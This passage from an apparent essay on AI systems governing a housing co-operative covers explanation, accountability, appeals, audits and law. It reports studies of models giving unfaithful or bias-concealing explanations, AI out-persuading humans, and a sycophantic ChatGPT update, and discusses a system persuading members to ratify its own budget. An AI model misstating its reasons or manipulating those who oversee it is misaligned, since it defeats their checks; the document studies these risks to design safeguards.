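The argument matters most when the decision-maker reaches the right decision in the wrong way. Suppose the system puts a household's repair last under a rule that members never adopted, but the proper rule would also have put it last. That household has lost nothing and perhaps has no complaint, but the other 399 households do, because the system is governing them by something other than their own rules.

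On this view, the co-operative needn't write a detailed explanation of every repair, as long as it can explain any of them on request and show how the system works as a whole. The explanation must be clear to a reasonably competent member who makes some effort, and it must cover much that a single household would never ask about. Lazar wants it to show which rules the system really applied, what data it used and whether it treated like cases alike. Members should also be able to learn whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, what each person involved did, and who authorised them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an explanation of this kind showed that the system was averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

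Lazar's order of priority is less convincing where one household bears nearly all the harm. A family that has waited three months under a leaking ceiling deserves reasons specific to its case, which a description of the system won't provide. Lazar allows for this, since the right level of detail depends on the stakes. The budget, by contrast, affects everyone, so one good explanation can serve both the community and the people who lost out.

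### Justifying a decision and explaining it

A justification gives grounds for accepting a decision, while an explanation describes how the decision was made. For example, a system might justify a second lift on the grounds that older residents can't manage the stairs, when it actually chose the lift because of one very long comment or a typing error in a cost. The stairs would still be a good reason for the lift, but they wouldn't explain the system's decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, notes that early explanation systems mostly gave users justifications, which can deceive if their purpose is to convince.

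Members need to see how a decision was reached and to judge whether the method was fair. Equal Shares makes both easy, because anyone can repeat the calculation and members can argue about whether the rule is fair. A language model's judgement is harder to explain. Nobody can usefully trace it through the computation, and any reasons the system writes are also output from the same model, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how well those reasons match what produced the judgement.

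Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's stated reasons help an observer to predict its behaviour. They gave 18 models cases to judge, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and recorded each answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

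gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. A model's stated reasons are therefore informative, though they leave out most of what an observer would need to predict correctly.

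Mayne and colleagues found that about 7% of leading models' explanations for their decisions were so wrong that they misled every predictor trying to anticipate the model's behavior. In one moral dilemma, a car could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. More capable models may not solve this, since the researchers found no clear link between size and faithfulness among the commercial models they tested.

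A model's explanation can also leave out a factor that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such factors in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found some in every model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as grounds for rejecting one applicant but as acceptable for the other.

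Nobody could see an effect of that size in a single decision. If the older households made 160 repair requests a year, it would change the decision on about six of them. Some hidden factors may also be legitimate but missing from the model's explanation, so somebody has to judge each one.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that when small open models gave a missing fact as their reason for rejecting an option, the option's description contained that fact about 32% of the time. A household could catch this cruder mistake by reading its own file, but it could not detect the hidden effect of religion that way.

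The co-operative should therefore check a model's stated reasons, and not publish them as the reasons for a decision. People rationalise too, but Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing anyone's private motives, by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and how they treated similar cases. The co-operative can do the same for its AI system. It could test the system on 200 old repair requests. It should first run them twice unchanged, as it does before accepting an update, to see how much the order varies anyway. It could then change only the resident's age and see how many requests move up or down the list. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model's stated reasons can also vary between identical runs.

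### Trust among people who lost

A good explanation can help people on the losing side accept a decision, even though it may not change anyone's mind. Fulay's experiment on losers' consent measured this with 181 participants in four groups of 42 to 48 people. Two groups had spoken to the AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. One of those groups and one of the other two later used the display of other people's experiences. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone against them.

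The display showed the crowd as a field of avatars. Each avatar's position depended on the person's predicted support for the proposal and on how relevant their experience was. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, where they could read interview extracts and hear the person's voice.

| What participants reported | Effect of the display, in standard deviations | p-value |
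|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The first four rows make up Fulay's measure of perceived legitimacy. An effect of 0.71 is large. It would move a middle-ranked participant past about a quarter of the others. The effects on willingness to abide and on feeling heard were smaller and less certain. The display didn't reliably make people more curious about the other participants or more willing to talk to them, and one participant feared that a conversation with an opponent would end badly.

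These estimates are for people who had not taken the interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was only about 0.18, because the two treatments' combined effect was 0.53 less than the sum of their separate effects. Fulay suggests that the interviewed participants felt more invested and so took losing harder. The smaller figure may be the better guide for the co-operative, since it will have consulted its members before it decides.

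The participants were American crowdworkers, paid $10 an hour to judge strangers' views on policies that would never take effect. They had less at stake than an older resident who must keep climbing the stairs after losing a vote on a lift. The groups without the display learned little more than the result, so a plain written explanation might have produced much of the same gain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the background stories or the picture of the crowd.

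The researchers had also staged the results. They wanted every participant to lose, so they chose which profiles each person saw to make the crowd's average support match the announced result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the display increased trust in decisions that nobody had made. One participant suspected that the percentages were false and was reassured by hearing their own recording.

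### When explaining becomes persuading

An explanation succeeds if members can judge the decision for themselves, even if they decide it is wrong, whereas persuasion succeeds if they agree. A system that drafts the budget and answers questions about it before the vote could easily move from explaining to persuading, especially if the board measures the system's success by how many households vote yes.

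Current AI systems are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

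Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

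The AI systems' advantage came largely from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had had extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought the speaker had made things up.

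Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a ratification vote may take place within days of the conversation. Suppose 190 households favour the draft budget and 210 oppose it, and 50 of the opponents discuss it with the system. In the experiments, 48% of those who began as opponents ended up supporting the AI's position. At that rate, 24 households would switch and the draft would pass by 214 to 186. Members with a direct interest in the lift are probably harder to persuade than paid participants, and a few people would change their minds without the conversation, but the draft would still pass if only 11 households switched.

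Ratification exists so that members can check the system's work. If the system talks them into approving its own draft, their approval is much weaker evidence that they would have accepted it on its merits. The danger is greater in private conversations, where the system could assure a family that the play area comes first and an older resident that the lift does. Both would then vote for the same budget while believing different things about its priorities. A member talking to the system alone also has to spot a false claim among dozens of others, whereas in a public meeting somebody who knows the facts can correct it. The system also holds every household's comments and repair history, so it could tailor its case to what each one fears. The board might cause all this unintentionally, just by instructing the system to "address members' concerns".

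### One text for everyone

The main safeguard is a single public text. The system can help write it, but once the co-operative publishes it, the system should answer questions only by quoting it. If a member asks about something the text doesn't cover, a person should answer and add the answer to the text. Limiting the length and speed of the system's replies would also help, but wouldn't be enough, because the slowed system in the experiments still matched elite debaters.

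A household that can only read the Turkish translation relies on a text that most of its neighbours can't check. Somebody who hasn't seen the original should translate the Turkish back, so that the co-operative can check amounts, dates, and words such as "may" and "must" against the original. Simplified versions need a similar check.

The explanation of a decision should include the main arguments against it, in the words of the members who hold them. If the system summarised the objections to its own draft, it could weaken them without anyone noticing. The objections should also get about as much space as the replies.

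Logs of the system's conversations should be open to inspection, but a member's question may reveal an illness or a debt. The two elected scrutineers could read a random sample with names removed and publish their findings. They could also ask the system the same question twice, once posing as a family and once as an older resident, and compare the answers. Members should know in advance that someone may read what they write. These checks don't cover members' own AI assistants, which may give them arguments for or against the budget in conversations that the co-operative can't see.

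### A model notice

After the members' meeting has ratified the budget, the notice could be as short as this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | We will pay for the play area, project A2 and the second lift, at €30,000 each. We will not pay for project A3 this year. |
| Rule | We used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each household control of €250. Members chose it before anyone proposed a project, so that smaller groups could also direct their share of the money. |
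| Evidence | 240 households voted for each of the three family projects. Their shares came to €60,000, enough for two. A lottery decided which two. 160 households voted for the lift, and their shares came to €40,000. The votes, suppliers' quotes and calculation are on the website and in the office. |
| The AI system's part | It estimated the costs, ran the calculation and drafted the budget and this notice. Two elected scrutineers repeated the calculation. |
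| Objections | "A3 got 240 votes and the lift got 160, so A3 should win." It would have won if we had only counted votes, but its supporters had already spent their shares. "€10,000 is sitting idle." That is too little for A3. It stays with the older households, whose shares it came from. |
| Who could have decided otherwise | The members' meeting could have rejected this budget. It approved it on 12 March by 231 votes to 118. |
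| What this does not decide | Whether A3 is a good idea, or whether we will pay for it next year. |
| Appeal | Write to the members' committee by 11 April. People will answer you within 14 days. We will sign no contracts until they have answered every appeal. |

The notice gives members' reasons for choosing the rule, because people who lost the vote may not be satisfied by the result alone. One of Fulay's participants complained that the only explanation on offer was that most people had supported the decision, which the participant said was "not a reason." The notice leaves out the system's own account of its reasoning, since the calculation doesn't need one and members can check the cost estimates against the suppliers' quotes.

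The co-operative can test the notice much as Mayne and colleagues tested their models. It could put one question to 20 members who haven't read the notice and 20 who have: what would have happened if the lift had cost €45,000? The lift would have lost, because the older households control only €40,000. If 8 of the first group and 17 of the second get this right, the gain is (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 75%. Members who answer correctly understand the rule well enough to argue against it, and some may still want A3.

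## Who answers for decisions, and how they are reversed

An older resident of the co-operative reports a brown stain on her ceiling. The AI system classes it as old damage and puts the repair at the bottom of the list. Three weeks later the plaster comes down and ruins furniture worth €1,200. She can appeal, but an appeal is of little use unless someone must answer it and has the power to put things right.

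### What the system itself can answer for

Accountability has three parts: explanation, judgement and possible consequences. An AI policymaker can handle explanation reasonably well, because it can keep a record of every request and ranking and answer repeated or hostile questions from the members' committee. When the committee judges whether the ranking followed the members' rules, it should rely more on that record than on the system's stated reasons.

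An AI system can't be penalized the way a person can. It has no money to pay a fine, and no livelihood or reputation to lose if it is dismissed. Members can vote to end its mandate, but this only protects them from further mistakes. A board member who expects to face angry voters has a reason to take care beforehand. No community should want an AI system to take care because it fears replacement, since that fear would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

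Changing the system's instructions may prevent another mistake like this one, but it doesn't compensate the resident or establish whether somebody was careless. People and organisations have to bear the consequences of a mistake, and the co-operative should decide which people and organisations before anything goes wrong. U4's *Government by AI* (2025) noted that when Albania announced Diella, it was unclear who would have to explain its decisions or answer for its errors.

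### Four parties and one ceiling

Four parties are responsible for the system's work: the body that granted the mandate and chose to use the system, a named officer who oversees it, the operator who runs it day to day, and the supplier who provides the model.

| Party | Main duties | How it could be at fault for the ceiling | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' meeting and board | Set the priorities, limit the system's authority and pay for oversight | The rules let the system dismiss a stain without an inspection | Members change the rule or replace the board |
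| Named officer | Check doubtful cases and stop the system if necessary | She saw a photograph of dripping water and did nothing | She explains herself to the committee and may lose the post |
| Operator | Maintain the instructions, data and logs, and report faults | Its software lost the photograph | It pays for the damage or loses the contract |
| Model supplier | Disclose known faults and give notice of changes | It replaced the model without notice, and the new version ranks stains lower | It pays what the contract provides, or loses the customer |

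Suppose the committee opens the log and finds that the resident attached a photograph that clearly showed water, but the system received only her text. Since February, the operator's software had rejected large files 14 times without telling anyone. Members had approved the model version in use, so the supplier is not at fault. The officer never saw the photograph and had no warning that it existed. The operator is responsible for losing the photograph, and the board shares the responsibility because its rules allowed the system to call a stain old without asking anyone to look at it.

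After dealing with this ceiling, the committee should find the other 13 households whose photographs disappeared, most of which won't have complained.

The co-operative should pay the resident first and recover the money from the operator afterwards, because she shouldn't have to work out whose fault it was. Until it recovers the €1,200, each of the 400 households, including hers, is €3 worse off. Compensation from a common budget helps the person harmed, but it puts little pressure on whoever made the mistake.

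### Can responsibility disappear?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine learns its behaviour, its maker and user may both be unable to foresee or control what it does in a particular case, and we can't blame the machine instead.

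The law answers part of this argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts ask whether somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Anybody could have predicted that the system would misjudge some stains, even though nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Courts and tribunals also look for a responsible organisation behind the machine. In 2024, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after a Canadian customer complained that the chatbot had given wrong information.

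Blycha and colleagues think that when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other, technical records can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person. A co-operative with one system and one set of contracts can do much the same by writing down the four parties' duties.

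Sometimes the system will make a mistake even though everybody did their job properly. It would then be unfair to blame anyone, but the resident still needs a dry ceiling, an explanation and compensation. The co-operative owes her these because its members accepted the risk when they adopted the system, and they benefit when it works.

A community that wants someone to blame may pick the nearest person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, which protects the technology's reputation. The bank staff Lee and colleagues interviewed were close to this position because they had to defend loan refusals they had not made.

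The co-operative's officer could easily end up in the same position. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a year, she has about 20 to review each week. An hour a week gives her three minutes for each, which is not enough to ring the household or send the caretaker. If the board also expects her to justify every change she makes, she will probably sign most of the list as it stands. Her signature makes her look responsible for all 20. She should answer for a decision only if she had the relevant information, time to consider it and the power to change it. Where she lacked any of these, the board should answer for not providing it.

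### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had human officials, an appeal tribunal and lawyers, but it still ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It spread a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the government said the person owed it money.

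Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$6,500 of income while on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the plainly false assumption that people on benefits earn a steady wage all year.

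Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. It took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The scheme did not involve a language model. The Royal Commission that investigated it described a rigid set of business rules that did only what officials had specified, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

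The government removed human review so that it could make as many checks on claimants in a week as the department had usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. A human investigator who wrongly assumed steady earnings could have harmed only the people they had time to investigate.

People who challenged their debts often had good grounds, and the tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains why this did not stop Robodebt. The government sometimes avoided making a formal decision that people could challenge. When it lost at the tribunal's first level, it did not appeal, which kept the rulings from becoming public. Successful claimants escaped their debts, but the government kept using the same method against everyone else. Robodebt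 most clearly lacked a safeguard requiring the government to apply the result of one appeal to all similar cases.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings and setting up a system to alert senior officials to rulings of wider significance. It also recommended that the government generally not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it. These changes would have helped much more than telling claimants again that they could appeal.

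Robodebt also shows that what looks like a responsibility gap can be a shortage of evidence. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, including a warning from a department's own lawyers in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. Claimants used the new evidence to allege that five senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

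No court tried that allegation, because the government settled again. It agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Some of the money is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. Beach expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

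### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Many lost their savings or fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Roughly 70,000 parents have since applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. Each of these is entitled to at least €30,000, which comes to about €1.2 billion before any larger claims.

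Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the role automation played. From 2013, the tax authority scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model that learned from past cases. It was not a language model. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the system did not show them why the scores were high. So they could not see when nationality had counted against someone, and applicants under suspicion had to convince officials who did not know why they had been flagged.

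The model selected people for investigation, but the punishment came from how officials and courts applied the law. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Even a perfectly fair model would have selected some families for this treatment. Parents most needed somebody with the power to decide that a €100 mistake should not lead to a €10,000 debt. Reviewers who could see the reasons for a score would have given them a second protection.

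Appeals failed in both countries, for reasons that were not confined to those countries. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, who attributes the failures to complex procedures for challenging decisions, a lack of legal aid and strong political pressure to be strict with claimants. A housing co-operative is smaller and its members know each other, but they might also be tempted to be strict. For example, a rule could send a household's request to the bottom of the list after one missed appointment. This would save the contractor time, but someone should be able to waive the rule for a resident who was in hospital.

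### Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

Both affairs suggest adding a human reviewer, though the Dutch officials show that this may not be enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

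*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from a real system. Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and for a time it miscalculated some scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they could judge the risk without the score.

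*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85%, and the second about 73%. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and none had to follow the advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but it suggests that training did not fully protect the doctors from being misled by wrong advice.

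People also don't always defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair and found no sign that they trusted an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. The affair may have made them unusually careful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to a good system can therefore introduce mistakes as well as remove them.

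These studies come from different kinds of work, and none involved repair lists. Together, they suggest that reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks and a chance to use it. The co-operative's officer could read the request and look at the photographs before she sees the system's ranking. If her judgment differs from the ranking, somebody would visit the flat. This takes longer than approving a list, so she can't do it for all 1,000 decisions, but she could do it for every reported danger and a random sample of the rest.

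### Errors that nobody appeals

Suppose 30 of the system's 1,000 decisions in a year are wrong, but only 3 of the 30 wronged households appeal, and all 3 succeed. The board sees 3 errors and might conclude that the system is right 99.7% of the time, when it is actually right 97% of the time. The other 27 households may not know about the error, because a household that waits three extra weeks can't tell from the delay alone that it should have come first.

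A random audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. If the officer checks 200 of the 1,000 decisions, she should expect to find a fifth of the errors:

200 × 30/1,000 = 6

She doesn't know the true total, but can estimate it from what she finds:

1,000 × 6/200 = 30

The estimate is rough, since finding 6 errors in the audit is consistent with anything from about 13 to about 60 in the whole year. But it is still much more informative than the three appeals. If 30 decisions were wrong, the audit would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding none of them.

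The calculation assumes that the officer recognises every error. If she misses half of them, she will find 3 and estimate 15. The co-operative can measure how many she misses by adding 20 invented requests with obviously wrong rankings to the sample. If she catches 10, she probably misses about half, and the 3 real errors she found suggest that the sample contained about 6. She should know that the board adds invented requests, but not which ones they are.

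At ten minutes per decision, auditing 200 decisions takes about 33 hours a year. The sample must be random, because checking only the decisions that look odd would find more errors per hour but wouldn't give an estimate of the total number of errors. Separately from this sample, the co-operative should check every case in which a person, as the charter requires, decided that a danger could wait. It should also publish separate results for families and older residents, because one group may be readier to appeal than the other.

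An audit can still miss a fault that appears only across many decisions, such as a slightly longer wait for every older household. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that the fault may lie in an AI system's combined effect rather than in any single decision that someone could appeal. The officer therefore needs to compare older households' waiting times with those of other households across the whole year, as well as check individual rankings.

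### Reports from the people affected

Residents may notice errors that auditors don't think to look for, such as a telephone line that cuts off people who speak slowly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI system should be able to report problems once it is in use. Someone combines the reports to look for patterns, and has agreed in advance what to do if one appears.

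Many complaint systems leave out the second step. The United States Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. This can help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at the complaints together. The staff of the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, by contrast, watch for any side effect that people report unusually often. Analysis of those reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly a risk for younger men, which a doctor could not have discovered from a single patient.

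Complaints on social media sometimes get a faulty AI system fixed, though social media wasn't designed for this. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and endorse conspiracy theories. The company reversed the update about a week later. The fault drew attention because it affected huge numbers of people and made for entertaining posts, so a fault that delayed ramp repairs for eight residents would not attract the same attention.

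The co-operative could accept reports by telephone, on paper or online, and ask for the date, the decision and what seemed wrong. Suppose 30 households report a bad ranking in three months. Older residents make 40% of requests, so about 12 of those reports should come from them. If 21 do, the excess is unlikely to be chance. But older residents might be more willing to report problems, so the board should treat the number as a reason for an audit, not as proof of bias. The charter could require that audit whenever five households report the same kind of problem within a month.

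It matters who collects the reports. The supplier knows most about the system and can change it quickly, but has a reason to play down its faults. An outside body, such as a federation of co-operatives, is more independent but can't change the system itself. The members' committee falls between the two and could share the reports with both.

Dai and colleagues connect reporting with the consent of the governed, which they see as ongoing while a government is in power. A vote to adopt an AI system can't cover problems discovered only afterward. Reports let members respond to what the system has done, provided that a bad enough pattern can lead to the system's suspension.

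### Appeal, reversal and suspension

A household should be able to appeal in writing, by telephone or in person, and have the appeal decided by someone who did not approve the original decision. Fourteen days may be too long to wait for a repair, so the co-operative could promise an answer within a day if there is a danger and within five days otherwise. The person deciding the appeal should look at the problem afresh before reading the system's reasons. If the household disputes a charge, the co-operative should not collect it until the appeal is decided.

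To reverse a decision, the co-operative should move the household up the list, repair any damage the delay caused, correct the household's record so that the same mistake doesn't count against it later, and look for other decisions with the same cause. If Australia had taken that last step in 2017, most of its tribunal's work on averaged debts would have been unnecessary.

Some decisions can't be reversed once they take effect. The board can cancel a contractor's visit before it happens, but it can't get the money back after he has finished the work. A short delay before larger payments gives people time to object. The €500 limit in the charter keeps most of the remaining losses small enough to compensate.

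Suspending the system has to be easier than reversing its decisions, because a serious fault may show before anyone understands it. The officer and the two scrutineers should each be able to stop the system immediately, acting alone and without proving fault. If stopping it required a meeting, the system might make another 20 decisions before the meeting took place. Restarting it should require the committee's agreement and a written explanation.

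The charter should also set an error limit at which the system is suspended automatically. Suppose the co-operative suspends the system if an audit of 200 decisions finds 12 or more errors. A system that makes 30 errors a year would reach that limit by chance in about one in a hundred audits, while one that makes 60 would reach it in about half. A lower limit would catch more bad systems but suspend more acceptable ones. Members should choose the limit before the first audit, when they don't yet know whether it will stop a system they favour.

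### Expiry and a working fallback

When the mandate expires, the system should lose its passwords and its budget, and the officer should take over any unfinished requests. The co-operative should keep the records afterwards, because a household may discover the damage from a bad decision a year later, and in the Robodebt case the crucial documents became public only after the first settlement. Three years might be a sensible time to keep them, with personal details removed as soon as nobody needs them.

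Communities can suspend or remove a system only if people can do its work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recounts that officials in Kentucky withdrew an automated fraud-detection system because it made too many errors, but social workers' jobs remained automated and less skilled.

Skills can fade faster than people expect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help spot growths during bowel examinations. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Ranking repairs is a much simpler skill, but it also depends on knowledge gained through practice, such as which pipes tend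 to burst in January.

The charter could require the co-operative to keep the list by hand for one month a year, which would preserve some of that skill. Twenty decisions a week at 15 minutes each take five hours, so the co-operative also needs at least two people with five hours a week to spare at short notice. They need the contractor's number, the authority to approve payments, and an up-to-date copy of the list that they can open without the system. The board could test all this by switching the system off for a day without warning. If the repairs stop, the board can't safely suspend the system, even if the charter says it can.

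### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

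Having somebody sign the list doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The co-operative's ranking might also be one if the board always adopts it. An ordinary repair probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply, but weeks without heating might. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a community should check the current text.

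The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it lists as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to decide who can receive essential benefits and services. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. A public authority that uses one must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also keep logs for at least six months, tell the people affected, and assess the likely effect on their fundamental rights. The Act mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the system. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

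Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already need safety approval from 2 August 2028. The list would probably cover a town that used AI to decide who gets housing assistance, but it doesn't obviously cover one that used AI to draft its budget, which might affect more people.

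Australia has changed its law since Robodebt, but Carney thinks the reforms do more for individual complaints than for faults that affect everybody. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to its privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. They don't have to disclose how the system works. A claimant could therefore learn that a computer had calculated a debt without learning that it had averaged their income.

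A private association has fewer duties than a town. The rules on high-risk public services don't normally apply to a co-operative's repair list, unless the co-operative provides a service on a public authority's behalf. Its members usually can't use freedom-of-information law to see its records, or ask a court to review its decisions as they could a town's. The GDPR still applies, and a landlord must still make legally required repairs, even if an AI system ranked them last. Consent is a weak basis for automated decisions in a co-operative, because a household that would have to move out to refuse hasn't freely agreed.

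Members' other rights depend mostly on national law and the association's rules. If the charter doesn't mention appeals, a household may have no practical way to challenge a decision short of an expensive lawsuit. The co-operative should put the rights to an explanation, a human decision and compensation in its bylaws, where the board can't remove them on its own. It should also insure the volunteer who serves as the named officer. The members' committee may have to judge a decision that its own members supported, so the bylaws should name somebody outside the co-operative to hear appeals against the committee.

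## Testing whether people accept the system

A household may say it accepts the co-operative's AI policymaker because it thinks the system is fair, because it got the handrail it wanted last month, or because it sees no point in complaining. The co-operative should still ask members whether they accept the system, because it will struggle to run one they distrust, and widespread refusal can reveal a fault that the board has missed.

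Acceptance suggests that people see the system as legitimate, but it doesn't give the system a right to decide. If 90% of households said in a survey that they would let the system decide evictions, the charter would still forbid it. A survey also differs from a vote because members who ratify a budget know that their answer has consequences, while survey respondents are often judging a system they have never used.

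### What people tell surveys

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported a 2019 survey in eight European countries, which had 2,576 respondents according to Gudiño-Rosero. In January 2021, well before ChatGPT, the university asked a different question in a survey for its *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). It surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States, with samples that matched each population by age and sex.

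The most recent answers come from Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's regular consultations with people around the world about AI. The ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants join online for 15 to 60 minutes and can answer set questions and vote on each other's ideas.

| Survey | Question, in brief | Answer |
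|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019, Europe | Should AI make important decisions about running your country? | 25% in favour |
| IE University, 2021, Europe | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an algorithm that uses your data to maximise your interests? | 51% in favour |
| IE University, 2021, Europe | Would you rather have a human or AI decide on your welfare payments? | 30% chose AI |
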